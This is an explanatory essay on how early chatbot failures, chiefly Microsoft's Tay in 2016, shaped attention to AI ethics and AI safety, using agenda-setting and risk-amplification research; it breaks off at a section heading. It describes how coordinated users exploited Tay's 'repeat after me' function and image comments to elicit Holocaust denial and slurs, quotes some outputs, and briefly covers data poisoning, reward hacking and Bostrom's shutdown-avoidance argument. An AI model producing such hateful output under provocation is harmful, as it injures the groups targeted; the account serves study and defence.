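# How early chatbot failures influenced which AI risks researchers and the public prioritized

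## Two research agendas and how news events can move attention

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Since 2016, a few chatbots and related programs have failed so publicly that people still cite them when discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft's Tay posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in March 2016. In 2017, news outlets wrongly reported that Facebook had shut down two negotiating programs in alarm because they had invented a language. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, made hateful remarks about minorities in 2021, and in 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. Later that year, Meta withdrew Galactica, a program for writing about science, after three days of complaints about invented facts. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes called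 itself Sydney, told a reporter that it loved him. Most of these systems were language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and that developers can adapt to hold conversations.

Writers on AI often treat early chatbot failures as turning points. Checking whether they were requires knowing what researchers worried about beforehand and how a news story could have changed that.

### AI ethics and AI safety

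Two bodies of research deal with the risks of AI. AI ethics here means research on the present harms of AI to people and groups, such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. AI safety is research on making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. Much of it is motivated by long-term risks, which are dangers people expect mainly from far more capable systems, up to human extinction (existential risk). Near-term harms are those that existing systems already cause or could cause soon. Alignment, a term both groups use, means making a system's behavior and goals match what its designers or users intend. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, draws roughly the same line between the two fields, though he calls both terms fuzzy around the edges.

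The two fields also tend to explain the same malfunction differently, so a single chatbot failure can serve as evidence for either agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, meaning that the designers told the system to pursue the wrong thing. This diagnosis calls for better technical methods. Ethics researchers more often attribute the failure to data, companies and institutions that together carry old inequalities forward, which calls for regulation and a say for the people affected.

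Some ethics researchers go further and argue that attention to long-term risks takes attention, talent or money away from near-term harms. Critics and supporters both call this the distraction argument. Roytburg and Miller pair it with engineers' complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Häggström thinks the quarrel rests mostly on misunderstandings, starting with the idea that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. If the pool is fixed, a chatbot failure that helps one field must take something from the other, but it may help both if the pool can grow.

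### Where the two fields stood in early 2016

The best-known statement of the safety agenda, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was then less than two years old. Bostrom asked what would happen if people built a machine that outperformed humans at nearly all intellectual work. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not care about anything humans care about. Almost any goal would also give such a system reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, since both help it reach the goal. If it overtook its makers quickly, they might not get a second chance to specify the goal correctly. Bostrom's usual example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips or the means of producing them.

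People well outside philosophy read the book. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter was mild and emphasized the benefits of AI. The accompanying research priorities ranged from unemployment, privacy and liability for self-driving cars to the control of machines smarter than people. Many journalists focused on the last of these and presented the letter as a warning from Hawking and Musk. Musk also funded a first round of research grants that year.

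So AI safety had a bestseller, famous supporters and a little funding, but not yet much technical work on systems that anyone could run. Roytburg and Miller credit a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. The paper came out in June 2016, three months after Tay. It listed five problems, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a loophole in its designers' measure of success.

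The work now called AI ethics had drawn less publicity. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, a one-day event attached to a large research conference in Montreal. A second followed in France in July 2015. The participants worried mainly that a program that learns from records of past decisions may also learn the discrimination in them, and they wanted ways to detect and correct this. In 2013, for example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. The workshops became a separate conference only in 2018. Lawyers, sociologists and scholars of science and technology also studied the subject, though many of them would not have said they worked on AI.

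Neither group had paid chatbots much attention. Fairness researchers mostly studied programs that score or sort people for loans, jobs or advertisements, while safety researchers mostly reasoned about hypothetical agents that pursue goals. A chatbot that insults strangers didn't fit very well into either area of research, so its significance was open to interpretation.

### The objection to the two-camp picture

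Sorting people into "ethics" and "safety" camps may create the division it is meant to describe. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the two camps stereotypes and dispute nearly every label applied to them. They argue that "near term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who work on these problems sound short-sighted. They also reject "long term", since failures to control AI may do serious harm within a decade, if they have not already. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that someone whom the police wrongly single out because of a biased program has no safety problem, and concern for future generations is also a moral position, so "ethics" should not refer only to bias.

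They also list people whom the division leaves out, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. Many people hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype, and members of both supposed camps tend to want regulation and to doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. The linguist Emily Bender rejects the division for a different reason. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, she called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical.

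Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences between the two groups. They think the deepest is over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Many safety researchers think this will eventually be possible, while many ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and good faith follow from that disagreement. Roytburg and Miller found that the two groups also seldom write papers together.

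The objection is right about people but matters less for topics. A grant for research on biased hiring software can be sorted without deciding which camp its recipient belongs to, and a paper may count under both headings or neither. Sorting still takes judgment. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had three academics classify Swedish opinion articles by whether they stressed a concrete problem "here and now" or a hypothetical or existential threat. The researchers could not use a cutoff in years because the writers of such articles rarely give one.

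### How news coverage moves attention

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage determines which problems people think about, even where it does not determine their opinions. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, describes the founding study, which took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. The researchers drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. Interviewers asked each person which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, the researchers coded the political content of the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news.

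They then compared how much emphasis the media gave each main issue with how often voters named it. The correlation was +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also checked whether voters took their priorities only from news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side.

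These figures are less decisive than they look. The paper's tables list only five main issues, so the near-perfect correlations appear to rest on very few points, from one town and a few weeks. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove an effect, and they considered two rival explanations. One was that voters and journalists were responding separately to the same events, though hardly any voters saw the campaign except through the media. The other was that editors were following their audience's interests, though five of the nine sources were national and none originated in Chapel Hill. Later comparisons have mostly found weaker but still substantial correlations, of about +.50 or better. The fragmentation of the media has since led some scholars to doubt that a common agenda still exists, but Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research in which issues with heavy coverage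 came to seem more important over time, while issues with little coverage did not.

The reply to the first rival explanation holds far better for the general public than for AI researchers. Voters in 1968 could follow the campaign only through the news, but AI researchers can read the technical papers, talk to the engineers and often try the chatbot themselves. Agenda-setting therefore gives a stronger reason to expect a much-reported failure to change public concern than to expect it to change what specialists study.

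The amount of coverage also doesn't determine what people think the problem is. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain view of what the problem is, who or what caused it, how to judge it and what to do. In its example, the Cold War frame in American news, a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral verdict, and support for the other side was the remedy. Omissions from a frame can matter as much as its contents.

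Suppose a chatbot repeats racial slurs. One reporter can blame the users who provoked it, which makes blocking them the remedy. Another can blame the company for releasing a product without thinking about the people it would insult, which points to outside audits or new law. A third can treat the slurs as a sign that engineers cannot predict what their systems will do, which points to safety research. All three might report the same facts. Entman cautions, though, that a frame researchers detect in a text may have no influence on readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

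Political scientists have studied how "focusing events" carry problems onto the government's agenda. These events are sudden, relatively rare, and harmful (or suggestive of worse harm to come), and the public and policymakers learn of them at practically the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their policy area. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to enlarge the issue or contain it. The response thus depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use the event. In early 2016, AI safety researchers had a few small institutes, and AI ethics researchers had held two workshops.

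Most of the early chatbot failures did little physical or financial damage. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They describe amplification in two stages. First, information about the event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, activists and friends, who strengthen some signals and weaken others. The volume of information, open disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and the images that certain words call up all influence this stage. People and institutions then respond, and the effects can spread from the company involved to its whole industry or to other technologies.

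Kasperson and colleagues' most useful idea for chatbots is signal value, meaning what an event seems to reveal about dangers still to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. A rude chatbot does trivial harm but may have a large signal value. Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework rather than a tested theory, and it does not predict which small events people will find ominous. It also allows for the opposite process, attenuation, in which people show little concern about serious hazards such as smoking or indoor radon.

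### Four links from a failure to a change in priorities

Taken together, these ideas suggest what a chatbot failure would have to do to change priorities. There are four links to look for:

1. **Heavy coverage.** Many outlets reported the failure, beyond the specialist technology press, and for longer than a day or two.
2. **A dominant frame.** Most of the coverage agreed on what had gone wrong and who was to blame, and that account pointed towards near-term harms or towards long-term risks.
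3. **Uptake.** Researchers, companies, regulators or funders responded in ways that one can trace to the failure, such as a new test, a changed product or a fine.
4. **A shift in concern or resources.** Polls, publications or grants moved afterwards, by more than earlier trends would lead one to expect.

A chatbot failure can affect news coverage, regulation or funding without affecting all three. A regulator may act on a failure that few newspapers covered, and a story can get worldwide coverage without changing any budget.

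The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that an event can draw heavy coverage and lead to new rules even when the public receives little radiation. One of the plant's reactors partly melted down on March 28, 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The massive coverage included a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days, which Kasperson and colleagues cite as an example of dramatization. The coverage framed the technology as out of its operators' control. The NRC lists new requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning among the changes that followed, and the industry set up a body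 to police itself.

The evidence for the fourth link is much less clear. Gallup reports that opposition to building nuclear plants rose shortly after the accident. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a poll in which 42 percent of respondents said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their opinion. But *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls in the magazine Resources, concluded that public support had not eroded. Opinion had begun to turn against nuclear plants before the accident. In October 1978 the pollster Harris found 56 percent of Americans opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 percent in favor, a sharp reversal of its previous results. When another survey repeated the question shortly after the accident,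 the results had barely changed.

### Why timing proves little

Harris had recorded a change in opinion six months before the accident, so someone who compared polls from the mid-1970s with polls from the summer of 1979 would have wrongly credited the accident with that change. Some of the regulatory response also built on earlier decisions, such as the NRC's resident inspector program, which dated from 1977 and was expanded after Three Mile Island. Other events may have affected opinion too. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in American cinemas twelve days before the meltdown.

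The same difficulty arises with chatbots. About a week before Microsoft released Tay, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a match that made headlines worldwide. Two months after Tay, the news organization ProPublica argued in an investigation that software for predicting reoffending was biased against Black defendants. If papers on AI ethics or AI safety multiplied after the spring of 2016, all three events are possible causes, and so is the rapid growth of machine learning.

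Citations are also a weak guide because a famous failure makes a convenient opening for an article. A researcher who has worked on abusive language for years may begin with Tay because readers know it, so a count of such mentions measures how well known the example is. Personal testimony may also be unreliable: 42 percent of people told pollsters that Three Mile Island had changed their minds, yet answers to the Harris question changed little.

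Stronger evidence of influence would be something that probably would not exist without the failure, such as a test built from the chatbot's own messages, a regulator's order that names the product, or a funder's record that gives the episode as the reason for a grant. It also helps to know what people had planned before the failure. If a research program was already under way, the failure may have brought it publicity or a larger budget, but did not start it.

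## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: what it did and how it was reported

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated the slang and humor of a 19-year-old American woman, and people could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft wanted to study casual conversation between people and machines, and it promised users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day, Tay had posted messages that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women who were already targets of online harassment.

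### From XiaoIce to Tay

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to do better, because it had run a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, since 2014, and that one had about 40 million users. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that XiaoIce's popularity had made the company wonder whether such a program would do as well in a very different culture.

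*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes the technology behind both chatbots. XiaoIce's developers assumed that most small talk follows patterns that people have already left on the internet. The program keeps a store of such exchanges, searches it for ones that fit the user's message, ranks the possible answers and sends one. The developers estimated that the store covered 51 percent of common conversations. They also deliberately made XiaoIce opinionated and unpredictable because they thought people wanted more than efficiency from a chat. These traits probably make a chatbot better company, but they also make its remarks harder to check in advance.

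Microsoft built Tay using what it called "relevant public data" and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay could tell jokes, play games and comment on photographs. Lee wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", tried Tay on varied groups of users and stress-tested it before opening it to the public.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet greeted the world, and early press reports described Tay as funny, confusing and a little rude. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. Users soon turned the conversation to race and politics. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted a tweet that blamed President Bush for the September 11 attacks, used a racist insult for the sitting president and called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got". Tay also called the game developer Zoe Quinn a whore. Quinn had already suffered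 heavy online abuse during "GamerGate", a controversy over sexism in video games.

Tay's statements were inconsistent. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that in the span of 15 hours Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer and also said it loved feminism. Shortly after midnight, Tay signed off, saying that humans needed sleep. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets, but users had saved screenshots.

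The company's explanation changed over the next two days. In its first statement, on Thursday, Microsoft said that Tay was a machine learning project and that its "inappropriate" responses reflected the way some people were talking to it. In a later statement, which appears in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Lee wrote of a "coordinated attack" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He apologized for the tweets and took full responsibility for failing to foresee the possibility of such an attack. Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day, in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, that Lee hadn't said what the vulnerability was.

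Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, on March 30, Tay came back by accident. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) described it as stuck in a loop, telling itself and several other accounts "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The messages flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay also posted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, in a statement printed in The Independent's *TayTweets*.

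### What is known about the mechanism

Tay produced some of its offensive tweets by copying users on command. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were produced this way. Neff and Nagy cite a report by the journalist Ethan Chiel that users of 4chan and 8chan, message boards known for pranks and provocation, told each other how to use the function, which is evidence of coordination. Copying a sentence requires no learning, so the usual account, in which Tay learned racism from Twitter users within hours, does not explain these tweets. Walker (2016), writing in Reason magazine, called the function "a poorly conceived piece of programming" and treated Tay's learning as a separate matter.

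Other offensive tweets did not depend on the command. Tay could comment on pictures, and people used this to get remarks about Hitler. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another user asked about the Holocaust, Tay replied that "it was made up". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) argues that such a reply shows no ideology. Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with words that often appeared nearby, but it had no knowledge of the event or of why denying it is hateful.

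Tay might have picked up those connections from its original training data or from its conversations on Twitter that day. Outsiders had little way to tell which, because Microsoft had described the training data only in vague terms and had deleted many of the tweets. Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users, but many other writers didn't mention this uncertainty.

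Reporters also had to guess about the filters. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said the developers had clearly not restricted Tay's vocabulary, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim of "a lot of filtering". Both may be partly right. According to New America, Tay had prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. But any filters Microsoft had installed did not stop Tay from writing about Hitler.

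The lesson of Tay depends on which explanation is right. If most of the damage came from users telling it to "repeat after me", Tay had an ordinary software fault that testers should have caught. If the training data was to blame, the case fits the early fairness workshops' concern about data that reflects prejudice. If Tay learned its insults from users that day, then strangers can corrupt any system that keeps learning after its release, which is a problem for both ethics and safety researchers. Many commentators assumed the last explanation, although it had the least direct evidence.

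### The dispute over blame

Quinn blamed Tay's design. After seeing its insult, she tweeted that this was the problem with "content-neutral algorithms" and that engineers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. The designer Caroline Sinders made the fullest case in an essay that Neff and Nagy quote. She argued that a bot people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, and that its maker is responsible for it. Microsoft had chosen to release a program that talked to anyone on Twitter, which had a long history of harassment, especially of women.

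Critics also pointed to precautions that Microsoft had apparently skipped. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the technology entrepreneur Azeem Azhar suggested a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. *Meet Tay*, a round-up of reactions from that week, quotes Ben Brown, who ran a company that made bots, asking why Tay had learned from unfiltered tweets and why no person had checked its output. There had also been a warning a year earlier, when the media company Gawker tricked a Coca-Cola promotional bot into tweeting passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

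Lee's defense was that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that AI developers often have to learn in public. Some bot makers went further. Alex Champandard, an AI developer, warned that blaming people for the bots they make would halt progress in creative AI, since nobody blames Photoshop for the pictures people make with it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in a blog post, *Bot authoring is not tool building*, that the comparison fails because Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was a single finished thing that Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to. She argued that if Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots, customers who built abusive ones would deserve the blame, but that Tay was "strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility".

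Bryson nevertheless praised Microsoft for owning up, while an article in TechRepublic accused it of targeting users "instead of shouldering the blame". They were reacting to different statements. Bryson quoted Lee's apology, and TechRepublic quoted the statement about a coordinated effort. But even in the apology, Lee put the attack first and admitted fault only for Microsoft's failure to foresee it. He did not concede that releasing such a chatbot on Twitter had been a mistake.

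XiaoIce, which used similar software, had behaved well with millions of Chinese users, but this proved little about how the design would hold up on Twitter. Its record seemed to support Microsoft's side by suggesting that American users were at fault, but Vanian offered a better explanation. XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to corrupt it. Neff and Nagy add that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. Microsoft removed these protections when it put Tay on Twitter.

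The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter on AI, published a lawyer's view of the dispute on its website. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, doubted that anyone would sue over Tay's tweets but asked who would be liable when a more important system learned bad behavior from the people around it. He had some sympathy for designers, since rules of politeness vary by culture and situation, and limits on what a system can learn might also keep it from learning useful things. But he also saw problems with holding the "teachers" responsible. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned a behavior, thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and some may not have known that a machine was learning from them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. His examples of riskier systems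 were educational software and autonomous weapons. He did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, although the institute was best known for warning about long-term risks.

### How newspapers told the story

Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) provide the most detailed evidence on press coverage of Tay in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*. They collected 56 stories from 13 online outlets. Three coders sorted each story using five frames that earlier researchers had drawn up for political news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and attribution of responsibility. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

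About half of the stories mainly used the responsibility frame, which focused on who had caused the problem with Tay or should solve it. Eight stories combined it with the conflict frame. Human interest was the third most common frame, and no story used the economic consequences or morality frames. The coders also recorded the cause each story gave, who it said was responsible and who it described as harmed.

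| What the story said | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Cause: an organized attack by Twitter users | about a third |
| Cause: the interaction between people and the software | 18% |
| Cause: a failure in the machine learning code | 14% |
| Responsible: Twitter users | 40% |
| Responsible: Microsoft | 17% |
| Harmed: Tay itself | 33% |
| Harmed: women and ethnic or religious groups whom Tay insulted | 12% |
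| Harmed: AI as a technology | 9% |
| Harmed: Twitter users or people in general | 9% |
| Harmed: Microsoft | 5% |

Only about seven of the 56 stories named the people Tay had insulted. Almost three times as many treated the chatbot itself as the injured party, sometimes as a "baby robot" that bullies had abused. No story explicitly discussed what hate speech does to people, and none raised legal issues.

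Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version. Many stories repeated Lee's claim of an organized attack, and 21 percent carried remarks that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, made at the company's annual developer conference, which opened on the day of Tay's accidental return. Other coverage fits their description. The BBC's *Tay* reported that the chatbot's views came from "nurture, not nature" and compared the episode to teaching a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), a news report from the day after the launch, cited Microsoft as blaming an "ill-willed campaign" to teach Tay bad things.

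The study's percentages may not hold for American or British news as a whole, because its general newspapers came from a ranking of the most-read titles in Spain, and its international and technology outlets were chosen for their influence there. The paper also gives the sampling period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first nine days after Tay's release. The April start date may be a mistake, because the stories rely heavily on what Microsoft said in late March, and the paper also says Tay launched on a Saturday when it launched on a Wednesday. The sample is small as well, with 56 stories, so each percentage point represents about half a story.

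On March 27, four days after the launch, Scherer wrote that the media had "overwhelmingly focused on the people who interacted with Tay" when explaining what went wrong. He conceded that most of the stories also stated or implied that Microsoft should have seen it coming. Some journalists made that their main point. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) called Tay's behavior unsurprising and promised to explain how the company could have avoided it.

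### Tay as victim and Tay as threat

Neff and Nagy studied the public's reactions instead of the press's. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between March 23 and April 6. They read the tweets for recurring themes, compared their impressions, and found two broad reactions.

In the first view, Tay was a victim, naive and harmless until people corrupted it, and its behavior reflected Twitter, millennials or American politics in an election year. One user asked why Microsoft should apologize when Tay had only reflected what people find funny. Newspapers gave a similar account.

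In the second, Tay was a threat. Users compared it to Ultron, a robot villain in the Marvel comics and films, and to Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. One wrote that the *Terminator* story now looked inevitable. Others suspected that Tay was studying human weaknesses in order to control society. These tweets already expressed long-term fears, since they were about what machines might eventually do to humanity and hardly at all about what Tay had done to Quinn. They show what Kasperson and colleagues meant by signal value, because users treated a trivial event as a sign of greater harm to come.

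Tay was weak evidence for such fears. Unlike the machine in Bostrom's argument, it was not very capable, pursued no plan, and contradicted itself within hours. The two cases are alike only in that the makers failed to predict what their system would do once strangers could influence it.

Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets fell under each theme, so it is unclear which reaction was more common. It is also unclear how seriously people meant their references to films. The Verge reproduced a surely sarcastic tweet whose author had watched Tay turn Nazi in a day and was "not at all concerned about the future of AI". Journalists made similar jokes. An IFLScience article opened by remarking that the path to Skynet had become a little clearer. Despite its headline, Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) warned companies that anything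 on the internet will attract trolls. A few writers were more earnest. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia called Tay "artificial intelligence at its very worst" and said it was only the beginning.

Experts who looked beyond Tay mostly imagined ordinary AI systems doing more important jobs. Azhar asked what would happen if an AI that learned the way Tay did were bidding on the stock market or deciding which hospital patients to treat first. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had published a paper on how AI could become dangerous, gave TechRepublic a mundane explanation. He said the outcome "was to be expected" because Tay was built to learn from its users and nobody had explicitly taught it what was inappropriate.

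### Which account prevailed

At the time, the most common account in the press was that malicious users had corrupted an innocent program. If the figures from Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues are roughly right, 40 percent of stories held Twitter users responsible, and at least 43 percent named neither the users nor Microsoft. Users were still blamed more than twice as often as the company, and Scherer saw the same tendency in the first days.

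Several things made it easy to accept Microsoft's explanation that users had provoked Tay. The company gave it within a day of the shutdown, and outsiders had no access to the software and could not confirm an alternative. The explanation was also partly true, since people on 4chan and 8chan had shared ways to provoke Tay. It also fit a familiar complaint about the internet. The BBC's reporter wrote that Tay had confirmed "what we already knew", that people online can be cruel.

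The explanation that blamed users did little to support either research agenda. A reader who accepted it would want better-behaved users, or a chatbot with stronger defenses against them. The argument that Tay's design was flawed, which led towards the concerns of AI ethics, was in print by the second day, but few of the 56 stories said much about the people Tay had insulted. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also found that risks played no significant part in the coverage, so the users who compared Tay to Skynet probably didn't get the idea from the news.

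## How researchers used Tay to build safety tests for chatbots

Most of the press had blamed Tay's users. Researchers who build chatbots concluded, more practically, that strangers will always try to provoke a chatbot, so its developers should do it first. Between 2017 and 2022, a series of papers that cite Tay turned this idea into datasets, filters and tests, and alignment researchers later adopted the same methods. Microsoft itself first tried the simpler approach of keeping its next chatbot away from difficult subjects.

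### Zo and the cost of avoiding subjects

At Microsoft's developer conference on March 30, 2016, Satya Nadella said the company wanted technology that learned the best of humanity, not the worst. He said Tay had fallen short and Microsoft was "back to the drawing board". In June he published principles for AI in Slate, including that AI must guard against bias and that people must be able to undo the harm it causes. In 2017 he told USA Today that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI.

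Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016. Zo deflected conversations about politics and religion, often because of a single word. In a 2018 Quartz article, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote that Zo responded sympathetically when she told it that people sometimes bullied her. When she added that they did so because she was Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in discussing religion.

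In *Let's Talk About Race*, published the same year, Ari Schlesinger, Kenton O'Hara and Alex Taylor argued more generally that a list of forbidden words may stop a chatbot from repeating slurs, but it also stops people from talking about their own identity or racism they have experienced. The list therefore mostly restricts the groups it is meant to protect. Such lists didn't always protect those groups, either. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about health care.

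By the time Microsoft retired Zo in 2019, it had published ten guidelines for chatbot developers, one of which was to respect cultural norms and guard against misuse, and had set up a team to attack its own AI systems. Nadella's remark suggests that Tay influenced these steps. But other large technology companies were moving in the same direction. In September 2016, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice.

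### Tay as a failure of foresight

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky made the fullest ethical case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They focused on "learning software", programs that change themselves in response to their interactions. Developers finalize the code of ordinary software before release, so someone can usually trace a fault to its cause. Learning software keeps changing, and even its makers may be unable to explain what it does. Miller and colleagues concluded that such software always has the kind of vulnerability that Peter Lee described in Microsoft's apology. Microsoft should therefore have expected Tay to do something unforeseen, even if it may not have been able to predict this particular attack.

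They proposed four remedies:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns.
- New laws should protect the public, with review boards like those that approve university experiments on people.
- Developers should be unusually open about what they do not know about a system.
- They should test and filter it more heavily than ordinary software before any outsider encounters it.

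Miller and colleagues also thought that human monitoring would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. Tay posted more than one tweet a second, so Microsoft would have needed a large staff or a much slower chatbot to do this. In their diagnosis, they also assumed that Tay learned its insults from users, which outsiders could not confirm.

Bryson argued in her blog post that bots should never count as morally responsible for anything, and that keeping responsibility with people would take both deliberate policy and companies willing to set an example.

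Researchers also cited Tay as an example of biased data. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over four collections of conversations commonly used to train chatbots. All four contained some hate speech, from 0.01 percent of a technical-support collection to 2.38 percent of comments from political forums on Reddit. Two models they trained on Twitter conversations then produced hateful replies. The paper asserts that Tay's training data contained the slurs it used, a claim that goes beyond what Microsoft disclosed.

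The same paper borrowed its definition of safety from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a year earlier. Under that definition, an accident is unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and an offensive remark by a chatbot qualifies. Henderson and colleagues cited Tay again when they warned that a badly specified goal can be catastrophic in a system that learns while it talks to people. Within two years of Tay's release, one paper had used it to illustrate both the explanation ethics researchers tend to prefer and the one safety researchers tend to prefer.

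### Tay as a security problem

Security specialists usually describe Tay as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material that a system learns from. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, lists it as "Tay Poisoning" in its public catalog of attacks on AI. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for a 2020 paper on the security of machine learning. The organizations feared poisoning more than any other attack, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. Tay had therefore shaped how some businesses thought about AI risk, though their concern had little to do with ethics or long-term safety.

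The label "poisoning" may still be wrong, or only partly right. A chatbot that copies a sentence on command has not learned anything, so nobody has poisoned it. Developers can prevent poisoning by controlling what a system learns after release, or by stopping it from learning at all. If the danger is provocation, they have to find out how the system replies to hostile people. The researchers who built the tests described below worked mainly on provocation, using models that had finished learning before testing, so they addressed a different problem from the one that worried Miller and colleagues.

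### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

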